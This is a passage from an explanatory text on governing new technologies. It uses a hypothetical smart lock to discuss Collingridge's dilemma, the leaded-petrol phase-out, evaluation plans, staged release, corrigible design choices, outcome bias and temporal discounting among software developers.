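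New technologies often do damage in familiar ways, which makes late discovery less likely. Parson remarks that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Late discovery is more likely when the mechanism is new. For example, chemists discovered only in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, gases already in use, were destroying the ozone layer. It is also more likely when the harm depends on how people will respond to the technology, as with the effect of smartphones on driving. Early discovery doesn't guarantee an early response, however. Parson notes that scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and had evidence of its importance two to three decades before it became a political issue.

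Of the lock's possible harms, only something like the dementia inference fits the knowledge premise well.

### How the United States removed lead from petrol

Leaded petrol is also a counterexample to the power premise. By the 1970s, refineries, filling stations and engines all depended on it, but the United States still phased it out, helped by several factors.

First, as the motoring writer Mike Fishwick explains, the US market began to require catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust but need unleaded fuel. Because lead ruins the catalyst, every new car with a converter added a customer for unleaded petrol, while older cars could go on using leaded petrol until their owners scrapped them. In Arthur's model, a growing number of users makes lock-in worse, but here it helped unleaded petrol replace leaded.

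Second, the government reduced the amount of lead it allowed and let refineries trade permits. A refinery that could cut its lead cheaply could sell its spare allowance to one that couldn't. Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found evidence that trading encouraged them to adopt new equipment more efficiently. This helps explain how the industry limited the cost, but it doesn't show that the phase-out would have failed without trading.

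The change to unleaded petrol was still awkward for some people. British filling stations withdrew a cheaper grade, *two-star*, to make room for it, and Motor Sport's *Matters of moment, December 1989* reported that owners of vintage cars feared valve damage and overheating. The magazine thought the fear of overheating a little irrational.

Collingridge wrote that late control is costly and slow, not that it is impossible. The American phase-out came about half a century after Henderson's warning, which supports the claim that late control is slow. The case also suggests looking for the conditions that helped the phase-out when judging other products. Cars wear out, a substitute existed, and the catalytic converter gave manufacturers a reason to build cars that needed unleaded petrol. A government could likewise require every new smart lock to open without a server, and most of the old locks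 would be gone within fifteen years.

Political choices partly determine how entrenched a technology becomes. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, describes policymakers who had inconclusive evidence about sustainability and were unsure which values should guide them. They therefore waited for better evidence instead of adapting their policies to protect their original goals, which allowed existing industries, including the sugar industry, to gain a firm grip on the technology.

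Collingridge thought nuclear power fitted the dilemma best, but Parson questions this example too. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the only large commercial reactor failure in the United States, has a projected death toll of zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and a United Nations estimate put later cancer deaths at about 4,000. Parson compares these figures with an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Nobody could reliably calculate the risks of a reactor, but operators could build several layers of protection into a fairly small number of plants, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. This argument answers the fear of uncontrollable accidents better than it answers Collingridge's complaint about large, expensive and inflexible technologies, since a reactor with a perfect safety record is still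 costly to abandon. Parson also counts the disposal of nuclear waste among the unresolved risks.

### Misreadings of the dilemma and proposals to loosen it

Genus and Stirling think many people who cite Collingridge's dilemma haven't engaged much with the rest of his work. Genus and Stirling are writing about *responsible innovation*, a field that tries to bring public concerns into research and development. Writers in this field often present the dilemma as a shortage of early information, and hope to overcome it by consulting the public sooner and encouraging researchers to reflect on their work. Others reduce Collingridge's advice to watching for errors and choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. He did recommend both, but he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, avoid very large units, defer less to experts and give the interest groups involved a veto.

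On this reading, Collingridge wanted people to judge a technology more by qualities they can observe now, such as flexibility and openness to criticism, and less by predicted outcomes. Designers can also learn from similar past decisions. The lock's designers don't need to know that their company will fail in year six, because they can look at what happened to the owners of LOQED and Kevo locks. This makes the knowledge premise much less of an obstacle. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) likewise points out that Collingridge criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep technologies controllable.

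Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment*, add that the problem involves more than choosing whether to act early or late. People also disagree about whose needs a technology should serve, and better foresight won't settle that. Collingridge offers limited help with this disagreement because, as Genus and Stirling concede, he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how people with little power would get a hearing. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may require large changes quickly.

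Parson proposes ways to ease both parts of the dilemma, limited knowledge and limited power. To address the first, he wants risk assessments to take disciplined speculation seriously. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new capability and state their uncertainty openly, even without an established finding to report. To address the second, governments would act earlier and on weaker evidence, sometimes by restricting particular uses or even the research itself. His example is home gene-editing kits, which already cost only about $200. He argues that governments have little left to control once thousands of hobbyists own such kits.

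Early rules can become entrenched too. *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* (2023) explains that European law separates the contained use of engineered organisms from their deliberate release. The distinction made sense when there were few uses, but it now obstructs projects such as a biological sensor for arsenic. Parson therefore wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redraw their controls as they learn, and would give technical bodies more authority to do so. He admits that this raises questions of accountability and democratic legitimacy.

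Genus and Stirling would rather strengthen democratic control and rely less on experts. There are arguments for both sides in the history of lead. In 1925 somebody needed the authority to act on Henderson's warning before the harm was proven, but a technical body in the 1930s would probably have turned to Kehoe.

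## Evaluating a design during its years of use

The lock's maker can't get evidence about year eight in year one, so it has to arrange before launch for someone to examine that evidence when it becomes available and for a bad result to lead to a change. An evaluation plan needs a *baseline*, which is a measurement of conditions before people began to use the product, and *indicators*, which are the quantities that evaluators will measure each time. It also needs review dates, a *threshold* for each indicator at which the maker must act, and a named person with the power to act.

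A plan for the lock might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Indicator | At the start | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that can't get in at least once a year | 5 in 100, with metal keys | 7 in 100 | Stop sales until engineers find the cause |
| Locks on rented homes | 5 in 100 | 20 in 100 | Interview tenants and review landlords' access to the log |
| Outsiders' requests for entry records | None | 10 a year | Delete records after 30 days |
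| Money set aside to run the server | 24 months' costs | 12 months' costs | Find a company or foundation to take over the server |

Without the baseline, the maker couldn't interpret the first indicator. If 4 in 100 households can't get in at some point during the first year, that is slightly fewer than the 5 in 100 who had the same trouble with metal keys. Nobody can measure the baseline properly after the old locks have gone.

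The maker should set the thresholds before launch. By year eight, landlords may bring in a third of its income, and managers choosing a threshold then would be tempted to set it just above the current figure. Yearly reviews would suit most of these indicators, with an extra review whenever the company changes hands. Scenario discussions can suggest other warning signs to monitor.

The last part of the plan is easy to neglect. An analyst in customer service may notice that police requests are rising but have no authority to shorten the storage period. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge also worried about monitoring by people who can't take an independent view of the technology, and that he wanted scrutiny to continue for as long as debate was possible, even for entrenched technologies. The maker could partly address the concern about independence by having someone outside the sales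 department run the reviews and publish the results.

### Long field studies

Yearly counts can show that something has changed, but researchers often have to follow the same people for months or years to learn why. Van Dam, Bakker and van Hal (2010), in *Home energy monitors*, did this with a device that shows a household how much electricity it is using. According to Electronic Design's *Energy savings via smart meters are elusive*, they began with 304 participants, let them choose after four months whether to keep the monitor, and 11 months later surveyed those who had kept it. Participants saved an average of 7.8 per cent of their electricity over the first four months, but the savings then shrank, which a four-month study would have missed.

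They also found that some groups quickly formed new habits and saved more energy than others, a difference that a single average hid. However, participants chose whether to keep the monitor, and those who kept it were probably keener on saving energy to begin with. Any difference between them and the others may therefore have little to do with the monitor.

Researchers can avoid this problem by making the choice at random. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes, describes how they did so with the energy reports that the company Opower posts to households. At three electricity and gas suppliers, they randomly selected some recipients to stop getting reports after about two years. They then compared the two groups to see whether the savings lasted without the reports. At first people saved energy in immediate response to each report, but eventually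 they changed their habits. This is more encouraging than the Dutch result, though a posted report and a wall display are different products. Researchers needed a long study to learn what happened with either.

People's relationship with a product can also change in ways that affect what designers should build. *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability*, a long-term study of smart homes, reports that participants at first wanted detailed information from a web dashboard (IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday objects connected to the internet). Later they wanted to think about the system only when something was going wrong, and their privacy needs changed too. Designers who interviewed the lock's owners in the first month would probably conclude that the owners wanted a detailed log. A year later most owners might never open the log, and would be unlikely to notice if it began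 to record more.

Such studies are rare in some fields. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) reviews 112 papers on AI agents for social good, meaning software that acts with some independence towards goals such as better health or education. Only 28 of the papers reported any real-world test, and five a field deployment. The reviewers accept that researchers should start with simulations, since deploying a system too early can hurt people, but they object that researchers often invoke benefits to society that a simulation can't establish.

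### New technology as a social experiment

When a company launches an unfamiliar product, it is in effect experimenting on its customers and often on other people. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) proposes treating such launches openly as experiments and holding them to ethical standards. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, a computer worn like a pair of spectacles, met this definition when it was launched, but a new bridge of a familiar design does not. Nuclear power is a mixed case, because operators have run reactors for more than fifty years but have hardly begun to store waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

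Van de Poel doubts that better prediction is enough, because some surprises will remain and people who try to foresee harm may concentrate on exciting but unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, later agreed that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Van de Poel would rather introduce a technology gradually, monitor its effects and use the findings to improve it. He takes this approach partly from the philosopher Karl Popper, who favoured small social reforms that people could learn from, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought planners usually have to "muddle through".

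Medical researchers normally ask participants for informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same rule for technology. Van de Poel sees three problems with it. A company often can't identify everyone its product will affect. Some risks, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, are collective, so requiring each person's consent would let any one neighbour veto a project that benefits thousands. And with a truly new technology, the information people would need to give informed consent may not exist yet.

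He therefore goes back to four broader principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. From these he derives sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment. For the lock, they would include the following:

- The maker has already learned what it can from laboratory and field tests.
- It monitors the effects without invading people's privacy, and is able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
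- It increases the number of locks deliberately, contains the risks and avoids lock-in.
- Everyone knows who is responsible for monitoring, adapting and stopping the experiment.
- The people affected are informed, have some influence over the experiment and can withdraw from it.
- Vulnerable people get extra protection, and the maker reverses any harm or, where it can't, pays compensation.

A democratically legitimate body must also approve the experiment. A majority might approve something that is terrible for a few people, so van de Poel also needs the conditions on withdrawal and vulnerable groups. The condition on withdrawal would matter to tenants, who have to move house to leave the experiment unless they can ask for an ordinary key.

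A maker could meet most of these conditions at moderate cost, but it is hard to say how much harm they would prevent. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a chapter summary for an Oxford University Press philosophy textbook, notes that nobody has formally tested the idea, at least not in an institutional form. The proposal fits a wider change in the ethics of technology. Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, wants ethicists to move from "assessing" a technology to "accompanying" it through development and use, spending less time ruling on whether it is acceptable and more time helping to shape it. This would give them more influence over the details, though an ethicist who has accompanied a product for years may find it harder to call for its withdrawal.

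### Staged release

The condition about deliberate growth amounts to *staged release*, in which the maker supplies a small number of products first and supplies more only if the results are acceptable. The size of each stage determines what it can reveal. If a fault in the lock will let a stranger into one home in a thousand during the first year, the chance of at least one such case among n homes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

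| Homes in the stage | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100,000 | Practically certain | 100 |

The maker would probably miss the fault in a first stage of 100 homes. With 3,000 homes, it would probably see the fault, and there would be about three break-ins instead of the hundred or so expected if it sold the lock to 100,000 homes immediately. These estimates depend on victims reporting the break-ins and the maker connecting them with the lock.

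Staged release works less well for slow harms. If landlords start to misuse the log in year eight, a one-year stage won't reveal it, and a maker that waited eight years between stages would be selling an obsolete lock. The maker could still study the first few thousand homes more closely than the rest, since they will always be a year or two ahead of later customers. This would give early warning of ageing batteries, but not of a bankruptcy, which would affect every home on the same day.

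### Choosing decisions that are cheap to correct

Finding a harm achieves little if the maker can't afford to fix it. Collingridge thought that mistakes were unavoidable, so he advised people to choose decisions they could easily correct. The *corrigibility of a decision* is how quickly and cheaply people can discover that it was mistaken and reverse it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes a definition in which the mistake itself must also impose "only small costs". Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy the *control cost*. Genus and Stirling explain that he preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody could estimate the control cost in advance, because people lose less money if they have to abandon such options.

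The lock's designers could make their decisions more corrigible by putting the electronics in a module that owners can replace, leaving room for a key cylinder, and using standard screw holes so that another company's lock would fit the same door. All of this costs money. Suppose that a rigid lock costs 100 to make and another 80 to change later, while a revisable lock costs 110 to make and only 20 to change. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the lock will need the change, the expected costs are:

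rigid lock: 100 + 0.30 × 80 = 124

revisable lock: 110 + 0.30 × 20 = 116

The revisable lock is cheaper on average, although in seven cases out of ten the maker will have spent the extra 10 for nothing. To find the point at which the two cost the same, call the chance of needing the change p:

100 + 80p = 110 + 20p, so p = 10 ÷ 60 = 1/6

The revisable lock is the better buy whenever the chance is greater than one in six.

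This calculation assumes that the maker will notice when the lock needs changing. If it doesn't, the revisable lock stays as it is, and its owner suffers the same harm as the owner of the other lock. The calculation should therefore use the chance that the lock needs the change and that the maker notices. If the chance of needing it is 30 per cent, the maker must notice at least 56 per cent of the time (1/6 ÷ 0.30) for the extra 10 to pay off. A replaceable module is a poor investment for a company that doesn't intend to monitor its locks.

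The maker's choice also depends on who pays. If owners of the rigid lock bear 60 of the 80 by buying replacements, the maker's share is 20, the same as for the revisable lock. The maker then has no financial reason to spend the extra 10, even though its customers would be better off. Governments or large buyers can give it one by requiring it to pay for later changes.

Croy's main objection is that Collingridge can't recommend corrigibility because prediction is impossible, since deciding how corrigible to make a design itself requires prediction. Nobody in 1908, for instance, could have estimated the cost of monitoring smog. The lock example is open to the same criticism. If changing the rigid lock cost 40 instead of 80, the break-even chance would rise from one in six to one in two, and the rigid lock would be the better choice at a 30 per cent chance.

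Croy adds that future mistakes may be trivial or rare, and that urgent goals, such as finding a treatment for AIDS, can justify a less flexible approach. He also thinks the advice to keep options open is too vague, because every decision closes some options and opens others. People need a larger number of *useful* options, and identifying those again takes some foresight. People can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system itself, as Collingridge wanted, but Croy is right that they can't learn what flexibility is worth this way.

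The objection is weaker when a decision resembles earlier ones. A lock maker can roughly estimate the chance from the history of similar products, and often needs to know only whether it is well above or well below one in six. Croy himself accepts that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and reliable prediction. He advises making sure that some, though not necessarily all, of the alternatives under development are corrigible.

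Another drawback of flexibility is that people can use it to make a product worse. A lock that accepts software updates lets its maker fix a fault overnight, but also lets a new owner of the company start recording guests' phones. Designers therefore have to decide who can make changes as well as how easy changes should be. They might let the maker send security fixes freely but require the resident's agreement before the lock records anything new.

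### Harms that evaluators miss or misread

Some harms are *irreversible*, even if the maker can revise the lock. The maker can delete the log, but a landlord who has already read it still knows which tenants had guests. If a violent former partner has used the log to find someone, the misuse may be discovered too late to protect that person. Evaluators can count such cases and help prevent the next one, but for harms this serious, designers have to rely more on prevention from the start, for instance by never storing the log.

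Other effects have many possible causes. Suppose that over three years burglaries fall from 20 to 14 per thousand in homes with the lock, and from 20 to 15 in similar homes without it. The lock then accounts for only one of the six fewer burglaries per thousand, and perhaps not even that, since people who buy new locks may also buy alarms. If the maker advertised a 30 per cent reduction, it would be overstating the lock's effect. The position paper *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) argues that evaluating machine-learning systems after deployment is likewise closer to working out cause and effect than to ordinary computer testing.

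Evaluators can solve much of the problem by setting up a comparison group early. OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government, describes a trial in which smart meters measured households' energy use before and during the experiment. Households with a display at home used 2.2 per cent less electricity and 6.9 per cent less gas than the control group. The researchers found no such effect for energy-saving apps or emails. The lock's maker could compare early customers with people on a waiting list, but only while there is a waiting list. Once a landlord has fitted the lock on every flat in a building, there are no neighbours without it to compare.

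Evaluators also miss harm to people they don't monitor. The maker will probably send its yearly survey to whoever controls the account, who may be the landlord rather than the tenant, or only one member of a couple. Zeng and Roesner (2019) observe in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* that smart-home products are often poorly designed for several users and sometimes lack even basic controls on who can do what. A company that designed its lock for one person per household is likely to survey only one person too.

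People who give up on a product also disappear from the results. Suppose 80 of 100 households like the lock, and 15 of the 20 that don't remove it during the year. In the next survey, 80 of the remaining 85 are satisfied, so the figure rises from 80 to 94 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. The maker could correct for this by interviewing former customers. It shouldn't try to do this by recording everything that happens at the door, since the monitoring would become one of the harms. Counts of failed openings, without names or exact times, would be enough for most reviews.

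Finally, the baseline can change. Evaluators who compare each year only with the one before may accept a slow decline. A failure rate that grows by 10 per cent a year would never break a rule against annual increases above 15 per cent, yet after ten years it would be about 2.6 times the original. Comparing every result with the launch figure prevents this, but that figure grows less relevant with age. If the baseline is how often people lost their metal keys, few residents may remember using such keys by year twelve. Evaluators can report both comparisons and say which one they used for the threshold.

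### Judging the decision separately from its outcome

When a review uncovers a harm, the maker has to decide what to do about the lock, and it may also want to know whether the designers made a bad decision. The harm is a reason to change the lock, whatever the designers were thinking. But reviewers can't judge the decision by its outcome alone, since a careful team can be unlucky, and a careless team that leaves out the keyhole may never hear a complaint if the company happens to survive. They also have to ask what the designers knew at the time, what they could have found out with reasonable effort, and whether they chose sensibly given that information.

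People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they gave it 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version higher 44 per cent of the time and the unsuccessful version higher 9 per cent.

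This is *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how it turned out even when the outcome adds nothing to what the judge knows about the decision. Four further experiments supported the finding. In one, participants judged a man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice higher when they learned that the gamble would have failed (15.1) than when it would have paid off (9.3). In another experiment, participants were slightly more likely to predict that a physician would be competent in future if the physician's earlier decision had turned out well, although they knew that someone else had carried out the treatment.

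In the last experiment, participants put more trust in the worse decision-maker. They imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. The student drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to one that was half red and half black. Switching was sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, which suggested that the unknown deck had plenty of reds. Yet when both cards were red, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and only one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 less.

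The original medical experiment was very small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the decision at 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, which made the bias look like a failure to meet their own standards. In the replication, however, only 44 people took that view. They too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), but most of the others apparently saw nothing wrong with counting the outcome.

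Reviewers are sometimes right to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A commission investigating an accident, for example, can reasonably start by suspecting bad decisions. The outcomes of many similar choices also help people estimate probabilities. One lock maker's bankruptcy is little evidence of whether a 30 per cent estimate was sensible, but 60 bankruptcies among 100 similar companies would suggest that it was too low.

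Outcome bias is a particular threat to corrigible designs. The team that paid 110 for the revisable lock made the better choice given a 30 per cent chance of change, but seven times out of ten its managers will see 10 wasted on a feature nobody used. If they judge by results, they will tell the next team to build the rigid lock. The designers can protect themselves and the next team by recording at launch what they knew, how likely they thought a change was, and why they considered the extra cost worthwhile.

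## How designers weigh outcomes that lie years ahead

Suppose the maker sells the lock without a keyhole and goes bankrupt in year six. If nobody mentioned bankruptcy in the notes from the design meetings, the designers probably never thought of it, and someone could have helped them by bringing it up. But if someone wrote, "Company could fail and lock people out. Leave the keyhole for version two, so that we make the trade fair in March," then the designers knew about the outcome and gave it little weight, and they would have learned nothing new from another warning.

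The decision about the keyhole is an *intertemporal choice*, a choice whose costs and benefits fall at different times. The maker pays for the keyhole before launch, and residents benefit years later, if at all. *Temporal discounting* means giving an outcome less weight because it lies further in the future. People may do this because they like to have good things soon, or because they doubt the later outcome will happen. *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2019) follows economists in separating these reasons, but most experiments measure only their combined effect.

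### Measuring how much people discount

In the standard economic model, people discount at a constant rate:

FV = PV × e^(rt)

PV is an amount available now, FV is the later amount that the person finds equally attractive, t is the delay in years, and r is the yearly discount rate. Solving for r gives:

r = ln(FV ÷ PV) ÷ t

For example, someone who wants 20 saved days of work in two years in place of 5 now has a rate of ln(20 ÷ 5) ÷ 2 = 1.386 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.69, or about 69 per cent a year. Because this rate compounds continuously, the number of days the person wants doubles with each year of waiting: 5 now, 10 in a year, 20 in two.

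Few people discount at a constant rate, however. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked students how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $30 in three months, $60 in a year and $100 in three years, which Becker and colleagues convert into yearly rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. *Hyperbolic discounting* is a model in which the rate falls with delay in this way:

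PV = FV ÷ (1 + kt)

Here k measures how steeply the person discounts. For someone who wants 20 days in two years in place of 5 now, k is 1.5. The two models agree at two years but differ greatly over the life of a lock. The table gives the present weight of a harm of size 100, with a constant rate of 5 per cent, closer to an ordinary interest rate, for comparison:

| Years until the harm | Constant rate of 5% | Constant rate of 69% | Hyperbolic, k = 1.5 |
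|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 90 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 74 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 15 | 47 | 0.003 | 4.3 |

Two teams that agree on every fact can therefore make opposite decisions. Suppose a keyhole costs 3 per lock, the maker has a 20 per cent chance of failing in year six, and a failure would cost the resident 40. The expected loss is 8. At a continuously compounded discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that loss is worth 5.9 today, which is more than the keyhole costs, so the team includes it. At 69 per cent, the loss is worth about 0.1, and the team leaves the keyhole out.

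People who discount hyperbolically may also change their minds as the time to act approaches. Suppose a team plans to launch a new model in five years. Leaving out the keyhole would be worth 10 to the team at launch, and including it would be worth 20 two years later. With k at 1.5, these benefits are worth 1.2 and 1.7 to the team today, so it plans to include the keyhole. On launch day they are worth 10 and 5, so the team leaves it out again. A team with a constant discount rate of 69 per cent would never have planned to include it. Designers who repeatedly promise the keyhole for the next version may therefore be sincere each time.

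A simpler explanation for falling discount rates may be that three years doesn't feel twelve times as long as three months. In 2009 experiments summarised by Becker and colleagues, Zauberman and colleagues asked students to mark how long various delays felt. When they calculated discount rates from these felt lengths instead of calendar time, the rates no longer fell.

### What software developers chose

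Software teams constantly make intertemporal choices, which they often call *technical debt*: shortcuts that save work now but create more work later. When Becker, Walker and McCord (2017) first searched the field's literature for *A Systematic Literature Review on Intertemporal Choice in Software Engineering*, they found no paper that used the term "intertemporal choice". Researchers had written very little about how engineers actually make such decisions, though they had written a great deal about how engineers should make them.

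In December 2018, Becker and colleagues asked 33 developers at two large Greek companies, whose products typically last ten years or more, to imagine managing a project with a week to spare. The developers could spend five person-days either building a feature planned for the next stage or adding a library, a package of ready-made code. The library would do nothing new for users but had a 60 per cent chance of saving work later in the project. The developers wrote down the smallest saving that would make them prefer the library, first for a one-year project and then for projects of up to ten years.

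A saving of 8.3 days would just offset the five days on average (8.3 × 0.6 ≈ 5), but the developers' answers ranged from 1 to 80 days. At both companies, the median discount rate was about 70 per cent when the project grew from one year to two, and roughly 40 per cent by the fifth year. The developers differed most over short projects. Three at the larger company gave the same answer for every project length, so they didn't discount at all.

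Some participants reasoned carefully. One wanted the five days back plus one day of profit, and asked for 10 days because 60 per cent of 10 is 6. But the question may have measured something besides impatience, because a longer project also gives the library more time to save work. One developer wrote that the library had to make up the time spent on it "at least over every year". Someone who wants 10 saved days for each year of the project will answer 10 for one year, 20 for two and 50 for five. The formula compares the later answers with the one-year answer and gives rates of 69 per cent (ln 2 ÷ 1) for two years and 40 per cent (ln 5 ÷ 4) for five, almost exactly the reported medians. Yet this person wants a steady return and may not mind waiting. Becker and colleagues noticed that some participants thought in yearly savings, but they expected this to make the measured rates too low, as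 it would if people wrote down the figure for a single year. We can't tell from the medians how many people gave a single year's figure and how many multiplied it by the number of years.

The data don't show whether a constant-rate or a hyperbolic formula describes developers better. *How much is a 1 hour investment today worth a year from now* (2019), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, re-analysed the data and could fit both curves, but found the answers too varied to put much weight on either. Several developers even asked for smaller savings as the project got longer.

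Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, repeated the questionnaire with 129 people in six countries. Most were professionals, 44 of them from a single Greek company, and 13 were students. The median discount rate again fell as projects got longer, but at roughly 20 to 40 per cent it was lower than in the first study. Individual answers ranged from 1 to 700 days.

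This time the researchers also looked for traits associated with less discounting. People with broader experience discounted less, while age, years of work, training and the team's style of working made no detectable difference. To measure breadth, the researchers asked participants which of seven kinds of work they had been responsible for, such as testing, maintenance or project management. They scored each person's discounting across all the project lengths on a scale where 9 means none and lower scores mean more. The median score was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for people with broad experience.

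Fagerholm and colleagues suggest that people who have held many roles can picture distant consequences more easily, and they advise companies to consider this when assigning long-term work. For the lock, that might mean inviting someone who has answered calls from locked-out customers. The advice is easy to act on, but the evidence for it is modest. The researchers tested five traits, and even if none of them mattered, at least one would look this strong by chance about one time in ten. The median score also differed by country, at 2.43 in Germany and 9 in Britain. More than a third of the German participants were students, who have had little time to gain broad experience, so the apparent effect of experience may partly be an effect of country, or the reverse.

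In *It's About Time* (2023), Fagerholm, De los Ríos and colleagues added interviews, sitting with 51 software professionals in Colombia, Greece and Sweden as they answered a similar question about projects of six months to five years. Of the 50 who gave usable answers, 18 discounted later savings, 21 were indifferent to the delay, and 11 favoured the future. Most participants did not discount on this task, so it would be unsafe to assume that a typical designer does.

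In the interviews, nearly everyone recognised the kind of choice the questionnaire posed, but in real work they seldom had a figure like a 60 per cent chance to reason with. One product owner described a debate over whether to record a type of error that had never occurred. Nobody could estimate how likely the error was, and the team decided against the work. A Greek engineer thought that job roles mattered too, since consultants want to show the client something quickly while developers want to save time later.

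All three studies used imaginary projects, so no participant actually gained or lost time because of their answers. The studies also share several researchers, and Fagerholm and colleagues warn in the 2019 replication that researchers who repeat their own studies confirm the original results alarmingly often. Becker, in *Judgment and Decision Making in Systems Design*, describes the research as continuing but mentions no newer replication.

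### When a high rate is reasonable

Fagerholm and colleagues point out that their question has no correct answer and that people can have good reasons to discount, so a discount rate far above the interest rate is not necessarily a sign of short-sightedness. Three of these reasons are easy to examine with the formula.

The risk of cancellation can justify some discounting of future savings, because a cancelled project saves no work. If a project has a 20 per cent chance of being cancelled each year, it has a 64 per cent chance of lasting two years. A developer who would accept 5 saved days now should then ask for 7.8 days in two years (5 ÷ 0.64), which is a discount rate of 22 per cent. For this risk to justify a rate of 69 per cent, the company would have to cancel half its projects every year.

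A developer may also sensibly prefer the feature because they expect to change jobs next spring and will gain nothing from work saved the year after. The company doesn't have this reason to prefer it, because whoever takes over the project will save the same number of days. If the company wants its staff to take the longer view, changing what it rewards would work better than telling them to be patient.

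Doubt about the estimate can produce a high rate by itself. The researchers stated the 60 per cent chance to keep such doubt out of the answers, and multiplied every answer by 0.6. But r depends only on the ratio of two answers, so multiplying both by 0.6 does not change it. If a developer believes the 60 per cent for a one-year project but thinks 30 per cent more realistic for a two-year one, they need twice as many days to expect the same saving. The formula then gives a rate of 69 per cent, even if the developer is not impatient at all. Other participants thought the library was a safer investment in a long project, which would lower their rates.

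These reasons apply to benefits that might never arrive, but they can be reasons to give a harm more weight. The lock's managers might say that year six hardly matters because the company may not exist by then. That is a fair reason to discount the profits of year six, but not the lockout, which the company's failure would cause. The more likely the managers think bankruptcy is, the more they should be willing to pay for a keyhole.

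### When other people bear the cost

The developers in these studies were mostly weighing their own team's time. A team that prefers five days now to ten next year lives with the results of that choice itself. If the lock's designers leave out the keyhole, they can launch earlier, but a resident may be locked out in the cold. Fagerholm and colleagues point out in the interview study that the people who decide may not be the people who live with the result, and that it is harder to know who will be affected when the result is further off.

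Some discounting is still legitimate here. If half the locks will be gone by year eight, a fault that appears then will harm half as many people, so designers should give it half the weight. A maker that will owe a resident 100 in compensation in year eight can also cover it by investing 67 today at 5 per cent. But a maker that discounts at 69 per cent would set aside only about 0.4, which would grow to 0.6 and leave the resident short by more than 99. Money also cannot make up for some harms, such as a violent former partner finding someone through the log. The designers' wish for quick results gives the resident no reason to accept the shortfall or these harms.

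Researchers could use much the same questionnaire to test whether people discount harm to strangers more steeply than harm to themselves. *Dataset and replication information for It's About Time* already includes a version that focuses on "an unnamed other". Distance from the people affected doesn't always lead to neglect. In a 2018 study that Becker and colleagues cite, developers were more willing to recommend repairing shortcuts when the code belonged to someone else's project, perhaps because they wouldn't have to do the repairs themselves.

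Designers can at least make their discounting visible. For each late harm, they can write down how likely it is, how bad it would be and who would suffer it, and only then decide how much the delay should count. If they reject the keyhole, they can work out the discount rate above which that decision makes sense. With an expected loss of 8 and a cost of 3, anyone who rejects it is discounting the resident's loss by more than ln(8 ÷ 3) ÷ 6, or about 16 per cent a year. There is some evidence that seeing the rate helps. In a 1999 experiment by Coller and Williams, also summarised by Becker and colleagues, students chose between earlier and later payments, and those who saw the yearly interest rate they would earn by waiting discounted significantly less. A scenario might also help by making the resident easier to picture, though whether scenarios improve judgement is a separate empirical question.

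## What different kinds of scenario claim about the future

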